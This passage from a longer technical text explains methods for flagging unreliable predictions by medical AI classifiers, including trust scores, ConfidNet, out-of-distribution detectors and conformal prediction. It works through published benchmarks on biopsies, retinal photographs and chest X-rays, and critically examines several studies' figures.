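The trust score, which Jiang and colleagues proposed, compares the predictor's answer with the outcomes of the most similar patients on record. Within each class, the software first discards a share of the patients with the fewest close neighbours, since they may be outliers. For a new patient it then computes:

trust score = distance to the nearest patient in any other class ÷ distance to the nearest patient in the predicted class

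Suppose the nearest survivor is 2 units away from a patient and the nearest patient who died is 1 unit away. The trust score is 0.5 if the predictor's label is "survives" and 2 if it is "dies". The method uses only the label from the predictor, but it also requires individual records with known outcomes, and the score depends on how the developer measures distance.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, with enough data and well-behaved classes, a high score means the predictor probably agrees with the best possible classifier. The prediction can still be wrong, because even the best possible classifier makes errors when similar patients have different outcomes.

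On five small data sets, the trust score found errors better than the predictor's own confidence did. The advantage shrank as the predictor became more accurate, and it mostly disappeared on images, which have many more features per case. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested the score on six medical image data sets. The score did well on some, but it did much worse than the predictor's confidence on kidney cells and on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where the network's internal features separated the classes poorly.

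Myers and colleagues also compared the trust score with their own score. For the GRACE model, the least trusted 1% of predictions had about the same error and AUROC as the rest. For the stroke model, the least trusted predictions were better on both measures. This comparison may be unfair to the trust score, which is meant for yes-or-no predictions. The stroke model's highest predicted risk was about 3%, so the usual cut-off of 50% classifies every patient as "no stroke". A low trust score then mostly identifies patients who resemble stroke patients, whether or not their predicted risk is accurate.

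### Learning from the predictor's errors

A more direct approach is to train a model to predict when the predictor will be wrong. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) introduced one such model, ConfidNet, and Corbière, Thome and colleagues describe a fuller version in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020).

ConfidNet's training target is the probability the predictor gave to the true diagnosis. Suppose a predictor gives pneumonia 0.67, heart failure 0.24 and neither 0.09, and the patient has heart failure. Plain confidence is 0.67, but the target is 0.24. The top answer must be right if the target is above 0.5, and wrong if the target is below 1 divided by the number of diagnoses. With two diagnoses, both limits are 0.5, so the target separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

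A new patient's true diagnosis is unknown, so ConfidNet has to estimate the target. This small network takes the predictor's internal features as input and is trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the target. A second training stage also adjusts a copy of the predictor's earlier layers, leaving the predictor itself unchanged.

The estimate is much less informative than the target. Take a two-class predictor with confidence c and a chance r of being right. The best possible estimate of the target is:

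rc + (1 − r)(1 − c)

If r equals c for every patient, this becomes c² + (1 − c)², which rises with c, so ConfidNet ranks patients exactly as plain confidence does. It can improve the ranking only where confidence is misleading. For example, suppose the predictor is 95% confident about some type of patient but right only 60% of the time. The best estimate for those patients is 0.59, compared with 0.68 for a prediction with 80% confidence and an 80% chance of being right, so ConfidNet would correctly rank the second prediction as safer.

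Corbière and colleagues tested ConfidNet on images of digits and everyday objects. It separated right from wrong answers better than plain confidence in all five tests, but the AUROC rose by only 0.002 to 0.013. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues found much larger differences in both directions. ConfidNet halved the AURC, where lower is better, from 0.010 to 0.005 on microscope images of lymph nodes, but more than doubled it from 0.062 to 0.143 on wildlife camera photographs.

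The main practical obstacle is a shortage of errors to learn from. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) warns that these methods may fail when the predictor gets nearly every training case right. Held-out patients give a more realistic sample of errors, but a predictor that is right for 98% of 1,000 such patients makes only 20 errors.

Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on a held-out 10% of the data. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the least trusted cases are mostly errors. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, this area fell from 0.60 to 0.38, below the 0.47 of plain confidence. Held-out data helped only on a task where the predictor made many more errors on new pictures than on its training pictures, and even there it helped very slightly. A larger held-out set would contain more errors but leave fewer cases for training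 the predictor.

### A learned rule for an ensemble

*DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to decide when to reject the answer of an ensemble of three or five networks. The small network estimates the chance of an error from two inputs, the ensemble's highest averaged probability and a number called disagreement. It is trained on held-out images labelled by whether the ensemble was right or wrong. The researchers then choose a rejection threshold that balances accuracy, calibration error and the share of cases rejected.

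Across twelve medical image datasets, the paper reports an AURC that is on average 68.2% lower than that of a standard ensemble using plain confidence. It gives separate results for six of the datasets. The table shows the AURC for ensembles of five models.

| Images | Standard ensemble | DEGRE |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
| Chest CT, COVID-19 | 0.0058 | 0.0020 |
| Intracranial haemorrhage | 0.0221 | 0.0043 |
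| Head CT, haemorrhage | 0.0334 | 0.0089 |
| Brain tumour | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| Brain cancer | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

DEGRE did better on all six, but the two haemorrhage collections account for about nine-tenths of the total drop. The percentages for the head CT collection are consistent with a test set of only 30 images. If the test set was that size, DEGRE rejected two images and left two errors among the other 28, while the standard ensemble rejected five and left two errors among the other 25. DEGRE therefore made three fewer referrals but caught no extra errors at those thresholds.

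The design also does not match its description, because the formula for "disagreement" does not measure how far the networks differ. The formula is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is the same for patients K and L from the section on ensembles.

With two classes, entropy depends only on confidence, so the second input adds no information. DEGRE can then beat the ensemble's plain confidence only by ranking some predictions as less safe than others in which the ensemble is less confident. That is possible, but it would be surprising if it produced such large gains on a yes-or-no question such as whether a scan shows bleeding. The abstract mentions variance, so the software may have used a different measure from the one in the formula. Nguyen Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the held-out set and that distribution shift can harm it.

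### Detecting unfamiliar patients

An OOD detector gives each patient a novelty score, as random network distillation does. It does not need to learn from errors, or even from diagnoses. Most detectors base the score on density, distance or reconstruction error, and *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compares examples of all three.

A density detector estimates how common data like the patient's are in the training set. A normalizing flow does this by learning a reversible transformation that turns the training data into a standard bell curve. With a single feature x that becomes z, the density is:

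density of x = bell-curve density at z × |dz/dx|

Suppose the logarithm of a blood test result x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The transformation z = ln x ÷ 0.4 maps a result of 1 to 0, the centre of the curve, and a result of 8 to 5.2. The density at 8 is almost six million times lower than at 1. A real flow transforms all the features together.

Distance detectors measure how far a patient is from the training patients. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account which features usually rise and fall together. For two features a and b, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation ρ, it is:

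distance = √((a² − 2ρab + b²) ÷ (1 − ρ²))

Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.8. A patient who is 2 standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the average patient. A patient who is equally tall but 2 standard deviations below average in weight has a distance of 6.3, even though neither measurement is more extreme by itself. For a neural network, developers usually use the network's internal features to calculate the distance to the nearest class.

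An autoencoder is a network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original, with the rebuilding error serving as the novelty score. For example, the haematocrit (the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells) is usually about three times the haemoglobin level in grams per decilitre, so an autoencoder could store both as one number, h, and rebuild them as h and 3h. It would rebuild values of 15 and 45 exactly. If a typing error turns the 45 into 20, the closest it can get is 7.5 and 22.5, and the large error gives this unusual combination a high novelty score.

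In tests on intensive-care records, the best detectors of unfamiliar patients recognised those from another database but were close to chance for some smaller differences, such as age. Even a perfect detector would miss many errors, because the predictor can be wrong about familiar patients and right about unfamiliar ones. Suppose 10 of 100 patients are unfamiliar, and the predictor is wrong about two of them and about eight of the other 90. Deferring all the unfamiliar patients removes two errors and eight correct predictions, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 8.9%.

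Jaeger and colleagues criticise researchers for scoring detectors on how well they recognise unfamiliar inputs when the stated purpose is to catch the predictor's errors. They found that the Mahalanobis distance had a worse AURC than plain confidence on ordinary test images from all six data sets.

### How independent the checker is

The methods that need the most access to the predictor also tend to share the most with it.

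| Checker | Needed from the predictor | Needed from patients |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability score | Risks for millions of made-up patients | Averages and covariances for each outcome |
| Trust score | Its answer | Individual records with outcomes |
| ConfidNet | Internal features and probabilities | Records with outcomes, including errors |
| DEGRE | The ensemble's averaged probabilities | Held-out records with outcomes, including errors |
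| Flow or autoencoder | Nothing | Records like the training data, without outcomes |

ConfidNet starts from the predictor's features. If the network in the collapsed-lung example has learned to detect little besides drains, those features may contain too little information about the lung for ConfidNet to find the error. A trust score that uses the same features would place the patient near other patients without drains, most of whom have healthy lungs, and would support the wrong answer. The unreliability score does not use internal features, but its summary statistics come from the predictor's training data, so an error in those data can affect both the prediction and the score.

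A hospital can make the check more independent by using different patients or different measurements. For the collapsed lung, a second model could use the patient's oxygen level and breathing rate, which do not depend on whether a drain is visible. This model might be less accurate overall than the X-ray network but still useful, because it would make different mistakes. The hospital would have to collect enough outcomes to train and test the second model, and could also use them to recalibrate or retrain the predictor if the vendor allows that. The argument for a separate checker is therefore strongest when the product is locked and the hospital can't change the predictor.

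## The case for conformal prediction: sets with a guaranteed error rate

The trust scores in the previous sections have no guaranteed error rate. An ensemble may give a patient a mutual information of 0.29 nats, but a doctor cannot tell from that number how often such predictions are wrong. Conformal prediction uses a score to produce a list of possible diagnoses that contains the true one at a rate the hospital chooses, such as 90%. This guarantee does not require an accurate or well-calibrated predictor, or a huge number of patients. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents the method as a way to make any rough measure of uncertainty rigorous.

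The list is called a prediction set. A hospital can treat a set with exactly one diagnosis, called a singleton, as an answer and defer patients with any other set to a clinician. Conformal prediction needs only the predictor's outputs and some patients with known outcomes, so it also works with purchased software that displays its probabilities.

### The algorithm

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction:

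1. Train a predictor, or buy one.
2. Collect a calibration set of n patients with known outcomes who played no part in the training.
3. Choose a score for how badly a diagnosis fits a patient. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the predictor gives to that diagnosis. Calculate it for the true diagnosis of each calibration patient.
4. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. Sort the n scores and use the kth smallest as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
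5. For a new patient, calculate the score of every possible diagnosis and keep those with scores of at most q.

Suppose a hospital has 19 calibration patients and accepts an error rate of 10%. Then k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. The table shows the sets for two new patients at two possible values of that threshold.

| Predicted risk | Score of "disease" | Score of "no disease" | Set if q = 0.6 | Set if q = 0.4 |
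|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | no disease | no disease |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | both | empty |

With a threshold of 0.6, a diagnosis stays in the set if its probability is at least 0.4. The set for the patient with a risk of 0.30 contains one diagnosis, and the set for the patient with a risk of 0.45 contains both. With a threshold of 0.4, a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 0.6. Neither diagnosis reaches that for the second patient, so the set is empty.

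The empty set is a consequence of having a good predictor, not a malfunction. A threshold of 0.4 means the predictor gave the true diagnosis a probability of at least 0.6 for 18 of the 19 calibration patients. It was therefore right about at least 18 of them, and the sets can contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time even if they leave out some diagnoses entirely. The hospital could avoid most empty sets by choosing a lower error rate, if it had enough calibration patients.

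### Why the guarantee holds

Coverage is the share of patients whose prediction set contains the true diagnosis. The proof that coverage is at least 1 − α assumes only that the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Drawing them all at random from the same population satisfies this assumption (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*).

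The short proof in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) relies on the rank of S, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis. Nobody knows S yet, but the set contains the true diagnosis exactly when S is at most q. The same formula produces all n + 1 scores, so they are exchangeable too. If no two are equal, S is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.

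The threshold q is the kth smallest calibration score. S is at most q exactly when fewer than k calibration scores are below it, which means that its rank among all n + 1 scores is k or less. There are n + 1 equally likely ranks, and k of them meet this condition, so:

P(the set contains the true diagnosis) = k ÷ (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

In the example, this is 18 ÷ 20 = 90%. Rounding k up can raise the coverage above the target, but by less than 1 ÷ (n + 1). Ties between scores can only raise it further.

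The proof does not assume that the predictor is accurate. If the predictor's probabilities were random noise, the sets would still have 90% coverage, but they would have to contain most of the possible diagnoses. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates therefore call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method.

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over all new patients and all the calibration sets that the hospital might have drawn. A hospital draws only one calibration set, so its true coverage may be higher or lower than the guaranteed level. This coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α, rounded down. With 19 calibration patients, the parameters are 18 and 2, and true coverage has about an 8% chance of being below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration patients, which usually gives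 coverage between 88% and 92%.

Exchangeability is a much weaker assumption than those behind Bayesian methods, but a change of hospital or scanner can still break it.

### The same ranking with a different threshold

With two diagnoses and the simple score, conformal prediction ranks patients in the same order as plain confidence. At a threshold of 0.6, a patient gets one label if the predictor's confidence is above 0.6 and both labels otherwise. A hospital could get the same deferrals by applying a confidence threshold of 0.6, but conformal prediction provides a reason for choosing that number.

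Conformal prediction cannot correct a confident error such as the one for patient D in the first section, who had the disease although the predictor was 96% confident that D did not. D's set would contain only the wrong answer unless the threshold was at least 0.96. The method allows a fixed share of sets to miss the right answer but cannot identify which ones do. A hospital that wants better ranking needs a better score, which could come from an ensemble or any of the other methods above.

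### Scores that adapt to the patient

With more than two diagnoses, the simple score gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to give too little coverage for hard cases and too much for easy ones. Adaptive prediction sets address this by scoring each diagnosis as the sum of its own probability and the probabilities of all more likely diagnoses. After calibration, the software adds diagnoses to the set, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches the threshold.

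Suppose the threshold is 0.9. A patient with probabilities of 0.67 for pneumonia, 0.24 for heart failure and 0.09 for neither gets a set containing pneumonia and heart failure, because those two probabilities add up to 0.91. A patient with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 gets a set containing all three.

When a model predicts grades of severity, the set shouldn't skip a grade, since one containing "none" and "severe" but not "mild" would make little sense to a doctor. Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz (2022), in *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging*, start with the most likely grade and add only neighbouring ones. They tested this on magnetic resonance images of 409 patients, with 6,093 gradings of how far the spinal canal or nerve openings had narrowed, on a four-grade scale. At a 90% target, the sets had 90.1% coverage and contained 1.28 grades on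 average. The simple score had 90.0% coverage and the same average set size, and almost always gave the same sets. The more elaborate score probably matters more when there are many grades or the predictor is less accurate.

The same algorithm gives intervals for continuous outcomes. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure, and the 18th smallest of its 19 calibration errors is 12 mmHg. Every new patient's interval is then the prediction plus or minus 12 mmHg. These intervals have the right coverage, but they are just as wide for a patient with stable blood pressure as for one whose readings vary a lot.

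The interval's width can vary between patients if we divide each error by an estimate of the model's uncertainty about that patient, such as the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions. If the calibrated threshold is 2, a patient with a standard deviation of 3 mmHg gets an interval of plus or minus 6 mmHg, and one with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg gets plus or minus 20 mmHg.

Angelopoulos and Bates generally prefer conformalized quantile regression. In this method, a model predicts a low and a high percentile for each patient, and calibration then moves both ends of that range by the same amount. If the model predicts a range of 110 to 140 mmHg and the calibrated correction is 4, the interval becomes 106 to 144. The correction can also be negative, which narrows an interval that was too wide.

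### Calibrating within groups

Coverage can be 90% over all patients but much lower in a small group. Mondrian conformal prediction gives each group its own guarantee by choosing a separate threshold for it. The groups can be age bands or ethnic groups, as long as the hospital knows each patient's group.

The software can also set a separate threshold for each diagnosis, using the calibration patients who had it. A new patient's diagnosis is unknown, so the software checks each candidate diagnosis against its own threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for "disease" and 0.3 for "no disease". The set then contains "disease" if the predicted risk is at least 0.2, and "no disease" if it is at most 0.3. Patients with risks between 0.2 and 0.3 get both labels. A patient with a risk of 0.45 gets only "disease", even though "no disease" has a higher predicted probability. This can be useful for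 a rare disease, because a predictor may give most sick patients risks below 50%.

Each group needs enough calibration patients of its own. If k is larger than the number of patients in the group, no finite threshold can guarantee the target, so a diagnosis with too few calibration patients has to go into every set. To avoid this, each group needs at least 9 patients for an error rate of 10%, 19 for 5% and 999 for 0.1%. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) adds that calibrating by group usually makes sets larger on average, and that smaller calibration groups make the actual coverage more variable.

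Bi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*, applied calibration by diagnosis to 3,434 people in a Canadian research network. Of these, 2,853 had Parkinson's disease, 410 were healthy, and 171 were in an "atypical" group, most of whom had disorders that resemble Parkinson's. The typical participant had no entry for about three-quarters of the items the models could have used. The researchers set coverage targets of 95% for the atypical group and 90% for the other two.

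| Method | Answer includes the recorded category | Same, atypical group only | Average number of categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single most likely category | 89.3% | 10.3% | 1 |
| Conformal sets | 93.4% | 98.1% | 1.85 |
| Sets combined over 21 analyses | about 99% | 100% | 2.29 |

The single answer looks good on average only because most participants had Parkinson's disease. A program that always answered "Parkinson's" would be right 83.1% of the time. The conformal sets almost never left out the atypical category for people who belonged to it, but they included nearly one extra category per person. The combined sets, which cover different assumptions about the missing entries, are harder to recommend because they included an average of 2.29 of the three possible categories, ruling out fewer than one per person.

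The 98.1% coverage is above the 95% target largely because the atypical group was so small. Each calibration had about 34 of its members. With 34 scores, k is 35 × 0.95 rounded up, or 34, so the threshold is the largest score and expected coverage is 34 ÷ 35, or 97%. A larger group would have allowed coverage closer to the target and probably smaller sets.

### Prostate biopsies

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) ran one of the larger early clinical tests, published as *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. Their predictor used ensembles of neural networks to look for cancer in digital images of prostate biopsies. They trained it on 6,951 biopsies, calibrated it on another 837 with a separate threshold for each diagnosis, and set the error rate at 0.1%. The test set had 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners.

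| | Benign (440) | Cancer (354) | All (794) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, predictor alone | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Wrong, conformal prediction | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both labels, sent to a pathologist | 125 | 50 | 175 |

Reducing the errors from 14 to one required referring 175 biopsies, or 22% of the total, to pathologists. This is worthwhile if the pathologists read those biopsies correctly. But the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of conformal prediction from the benefit of deferral in general. Deferring the 175 biopsies with the lowest plain confidence might have removed just as many errors, and Olsson and colleagues did not test that.

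The calibration set was also too small for the stated error rate. It had 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers, but a 0.1% guarantee requires at least 999 of each. The software dropped the label "cancer" only if a biopsy looked less like cancer than all 366 calibration cancers. By the rank argument, this has a 1 in 367 chance of happening to a new cancer, so the guaranteed error rate for cancers was about 0.27%. At that rate, about one cancer in 354 would be missed, which matches the observed result. The guarantee also assumes that the biopsies are exchangeable, but the 837 calibration biopsies came from only 123 men, so many were not independent of each other.

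Olsson and colleagues also tested the predictor on 179 biopsies with rare kinds of tissue that it had seldom or never seen. By itself it made 44 errors. With conformal prediction it made three, but 143 biopsies, or 80%, went to a pathologist. Of the 108 benign biopsies that can be mistaken for cancer, the system deferred 106 and called the other two cancer. That is safe behaviour, but the guarantee did not apply because these biopsies were not exchangeable with the calibration set. Coverage fell short of its target on slides from another scanner or laboratory.

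Grading the cancers was much harder. The predictor alone chose the wrong one of five grades for 33% of the 354 cancers. With the allowed error rate set at 33%, conformal prediction gave a correct single grade for 49% and two or more grades for 20%. When the researchers lowered the allowed rate to 20%, correct single grades fell to 37% and sets with several grades rose to 43%, so a guarantee does not help much if the predictor cannot separate the classes.

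### Controlling errors among the retained cases

A set with both labels always counts as correct in the coverage guarantee, although it gives the doctor no answer. Suppose a system has 90% coverage on 1,000 patients and returns one label for 400 of them and both labels for the other 600. All 100 errors must be among the 400 patients with one label, so 25% of those answers are wrong. A hospital that defers the other 600 patients would care more about this 25% error rate than the overall 10%.

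Selective classification, one of Angelopoulos and Bates's worked examples, controls the error rate among retained cases. In a made-up example, the hospital wants this rate to be at most 5%. It lists several confidence thresholds and starts with a strict one. It counts the calibration patients above that threshold and the errors among them, then uses the binomial distribution to calculate a 95% upper limit for the true error rate. If the limit is at most 5%, the hospital tries the next threshold, and it stops at the first failure.

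| Confidence threshold | Patients retained | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.85 | 150 | 4 | 2.7% | 6.0% |

The hospital would choose a threshold of 0.90. At 0.85, the observed error rate is well below 5%, but 150 patients are too few to rule out a true rate of 6%. If new patients come from the same population as the calibration patients, the procedure has at most a 5% chance of choosing a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit. If even the strictest threshold fails, the hospital needs more calibration patients or a better predictor.

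A similar procedure, conformal risk control, can limit other kinds of error, provided the penalty is bounded and does not increase as the set grows. For software that outlines tumours, the penalty could be the share of tumour pixels left outside the outline. To keep the average below 10% with 1,000 calibration scans, the developer chooses the setting at which the average on those scans is 9.91%. The margin corrects for the limited number of scans.

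Conformal calibration also works for the OOD detectors in the previous section. The hospital calculates novelty scores for familiar patients and uses the kth smallest as the alarm threshold, so at most a share α of new patients of the familiar kind set off a false alarm. This does not guarantee that the detector flags unfamiliar patients. COMPOSER, a sepsis warning system, includes a related check.

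A newer system, TRUECAM, combines several of these steps. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU, 2026) announced it in August 2026 after a paper appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. TRUECAM can be added to an existing model that reads digital tissue slides, and its main task is distinguishing subtypes of non-small cell lung cancer. It detects slides outside the model's scope, removes ambiguous or uninformative regions from the rest, and uses conformal prediction to limit the error rate. Pathologists review the uncertain cases.

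According to PolyU, both specialised and large general-purpose models were consistently more accurate with TRUECAM than without it. The researchers also applied it to breast, brain and kidney cancers and to a task with 46 classes. The announcement does not give the share of slides that went to pathologists, which a hospital would need to judge the gain. It also doesn't separate the effect of removing bad regions, which can improve the prediction itself, from the effect of withholding uncertain answers.

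Combining the steps also complicates the guarantee. If a filter removes unfamiliar slides before prediction, the calibration slides have to pass through the same filter. Otherwise the calibration set includes kinds of slides that the filter would remove in use, and the calibration slides are no longer exchangeable with those that reach the conformal step.

### What the size of a set expresses

A large set signals uncertainty, but its size doesn't show a doctor where the uncertainty comes from. For example, patients K and L from the section on ensembles get the same set when split conformal prediction uses the ensemble's average, even though the five models' predictions agreed for K and differed for L.

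Real cases show a similar mixture. Lu and colleagues found significant abnormalities in the scans of 17 of the 70 patients whose prediction sets were largest on average, compared with five in a random sample of 70. In 15 of the 17, metal implants or the patient's movement had spoiled the image, a problem that more training data would not fully fix. Of the other two patients, one had a large tumour and the other had a rare form of dwarfism, and more training examples might have helped with those. Lu and colleagues did not report whether the predictor was wrong more often on the 17 scans.

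Set size can also reflect disagreement between experts. Olsson and colleagues compared their sets of cancer grades with the opinions of 23 specialist pathologists on 87 biopsies. Sets with a 67% coverage target included 65% of the pathologists' individual grades, and sets with an 80% target included 83%. The match is encouraging, but these averages do not show that the sets were larger for the biopsies on which the pathologists disagreed most.

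*What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, October 2026) found a more precise link to epistemic uncertainty in full conformal prediction, a version that does not need a separate calibration set. For each new patient, the software adds the patient to the data with one candidate diagnosis, retrains the model, and checks whether that diagnosis fits about as well as the recorded ones do. It repeats this for every other diagnosis, and the ones that fit form the prediction set. The paper studied why these sets differ in size from those of split conformal prediction. Training on more patients tends to make the sets smaller, but adding the new patient also pulls the model towards whichever diagnosis the software has assumed, which can bring wrong diagnoses into the set.

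They call the strength of this pull formability. It is the rise in a diagnosis's probability when the model learns from the patient with that diagnosis attached. For a Bayesian model they proved that:

variance of the predicted probability = average probability × formability

For patient L, the five models gave risks of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, with an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.128. If we treat the models as equally plausible and then assume that L has the disease, Bayes' rule gives more weight to the models that predicted a high risk, and the average rises to 0.756. The formability is the size of that rise, 0.256. Multiplying it by the original average of 0.5 gives the variance of 0.128, as the formula requires. For patient K, all five models gave the same risk, so assuming a diagnosis doesn't change the average and the formability is zero.

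The difference in size between full and split sets is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, because each diagnosis is either in or out of a set and finer information is lost. Formability did much better. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that variances calculated from it performed about as well as the best existing methods in many tests on images and graphs. But the software has to refit the model for every possible diagnosis of every new patient, which sacrifices the low computing requirements that make split conformal prediction attractive.

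## Do the costlier methods find more errors than plain confidence?

In their retinal benchmark, Jebeli and colleagues tested most of these methods on the same collection of more than 242,000 photographs, which covers age-related macular degeneration (damage to the centre of the retina), diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma. They trained three models for each disease: a general-purpose image network, a network of the same design that had first learned from unlabelled retinal photographs, and the general-purpose network trained with focal loss, a penalty that gives more weight to hard cases.

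In each of the nine combinations, they compared plain confidence from a single run with the spread (standard deviation) of predictions from 50 dropout runs, 20 altered copies of the photograph, or an ensemble of five models. They also scored the ensemble by the entropy of its average prediction, which with two classes is equivalent to the confidence of that average. The table shows the AURC, where lower is better.

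| Disease and model | Plain confidence | Dropout, spread | Altered copies, spread | Ensemble, confidence of average | Ensemble, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration, general | 0.126 | 0.128 | 0.052 | 0.142 | 0.154 |
| Macular degeneration, retinal | 0.162 | 0.152 | 0.072 | 0.172 | 0.181 |
| Macular degeneration, focal loss | 0.122 | 0.168 | 0.132 | 0.126 | 0.165 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, general | 0.167 | 0.178 | 0.184 | 0.165 | 0.190 |
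| Diabetic retinopathy, retinal | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.236 | 0.155 | 0.194 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, focal loss | 0.163 | 0.250 | 0.267 | 0.164 | 0.269 |
| Glaucoma, general | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.042 | 0.078 | 0.106 |
| Glaucoma, retinal | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.071 |
| Glaucoma, focal loss | 0.072 | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.081 | 0.171 |

The ensemble's spread ranked errors worse than plain confidence in all nine combinations, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero each time. Dropout beat plain confidence in only one. Test-time augmentation, which uses altered copies, produced the largest improvements but also some large losses. With the general-purpose network, it cut the AURC from 0.126 to 0.052 for macular degeneration but raised it from 0.167 to 0.184 for diabetic retinopathy, so a hospital's test on one disease would have been a poor guide to the other.

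None of the methods made the diabetic retinopathy models safe to use alone. A hospital would have had to defer at least 94% of the photographs to keep the error rate on the rest at or below 5%.

### Five output layers on one network

These results are weaker evidence against ensembles than they look, because all five members shared one image network. Jebeli and colleagues froze that network and trained five output layers on top of it, with different random starts and different splits of the training data. Each layer computes a weighted sum of the same features, so it is effectively a logistic regression. Most of the disagreement among the layers therefore probably came from the different splits, not the random starts.

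If the frozen network does not represent some small sign of disease, all five layers will miss it. Gillis and Trappenberg treat such last-layer ensembles as a separate family that needs less computation. They say that only ensembles of full, separately trained networks give the strongest uncertainty estimates.

Some algebra explains why the spread did worse than the confidence of the average, even though both scores come from the same five predictions. Let p be the average risk and s the standard deviation of the members' logits. If the members differ only slightly, then:

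spread ≈ p(1 − p) × s

mutual information ≈ p(1 − p) × s² ÷ 2

Confidence ranks patients by p(1 − p) alone, which is largest at a risk of 50%. The spread multiplies this by s, and mutual information gives s even more influence by squaring it. If s carries little information about errors, as seems likely when all the members share their features, it mostly adds noise to a ranking that was already good. The benchmark's results fit this explanation, since in every combination the confidence of the average had the lowest (best) AURC, followed by the spread and then mutual information.

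### Ensembles of full networks

Ensembles of separately trained networks have done better, though usually not by much. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification*, Baur, Samek and Ma (2025) compared 13 methods on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings. They used two small network designs and trained each method from five random seeds. Full ensembles were among the best at separating right from wrong predictions, but most methods had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.75.

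One of the 13 methods was temperature scaling. Each finding is a yes-or-no label, so scaling doesn't change the ranking of patients, and its result can be used as the result for plain confidence. Baur and colleagues did not include temperature scaling among the clearly worse methods, so the ensembles probably beat plain confidence by no more than about 0.05.

Even that result may make the ensembles look better than they are. For each method, the researchers calculated total entropy, expected entropy and mutual information, and reported whichever had the highest AUROC. A method that runs one network once has no disagreement to measure, so it effectively had only one score. Baur and colleagues still recommend ensembles whenever a hospital can afford them, partly because they also did well at detecting artificially degraded images.

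The gains were also small in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), which compared one network with three for outlining brain tumours on 271 held-out cases. The AUROC for detecting errors in the outlines rose by 0.004 to 0.009, depending on the part of the tumour. Calibration improved more, with the ECE falling from 0.069–0.075 to 0.059–0.065. Nearly all the differences were statistically significant, but a gain of 0.009 in AUROC would change few decisions about which cases to defer.

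The best result for a full ensemble comes from cervical screening. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, trained two small networks of different designs on 917 images of single cells and averaged their probabilities. The ensemble had an AURC of 0.0022, compared with 0.0045 for the better of the two networks, with no significant difference in accuracy. However, its ECE was worse (0.034 against 0.025), and it classified 14 abnormal cells as normal, compared with 10 for the single network.

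Albzour and Lam used the confidence of the averaged prediction as their trust estimate, so their study does not test disagreement between the networks. It does show that averaging two networks can make plain confidence a better guide to errors. If one network is confidently wrong about a cell and the other is not, the averaged prediction is less confident and the cell moves down the confidence ranking.

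In *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, Laksara and Thayasivam (2025) built an ensemble of nine fully trained networks for chest X-rays, but they did not test how well its uncertainty estimates identified errors. The ensemble's average AUROC across 14 diseases was 0.8559, against 0.8514 for its best single member. They chose the nine networks from 14 candidates partly by their AUROC on the test set, which favours the ensemble.

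Laksara and Thayasivam turned to an ensemble because they measured an ECE of 0.759 for Monte Carlo dropout, against 0.073 for the ensemble. The dropout figure is probably a calculation error. ECE can never exceed the square root of the Brier score, and they report a Brier score of 0.063 for dropout, so an ECE computed from the same probabilities could be at most about 0.25. They also give no ECE for a single ordinary network, so the study does not show that the ensemble improved calibration.

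Outside medicine, *probly* (2026) found no single best method but reports that deep ensembles were consistently among the best across several tasks.

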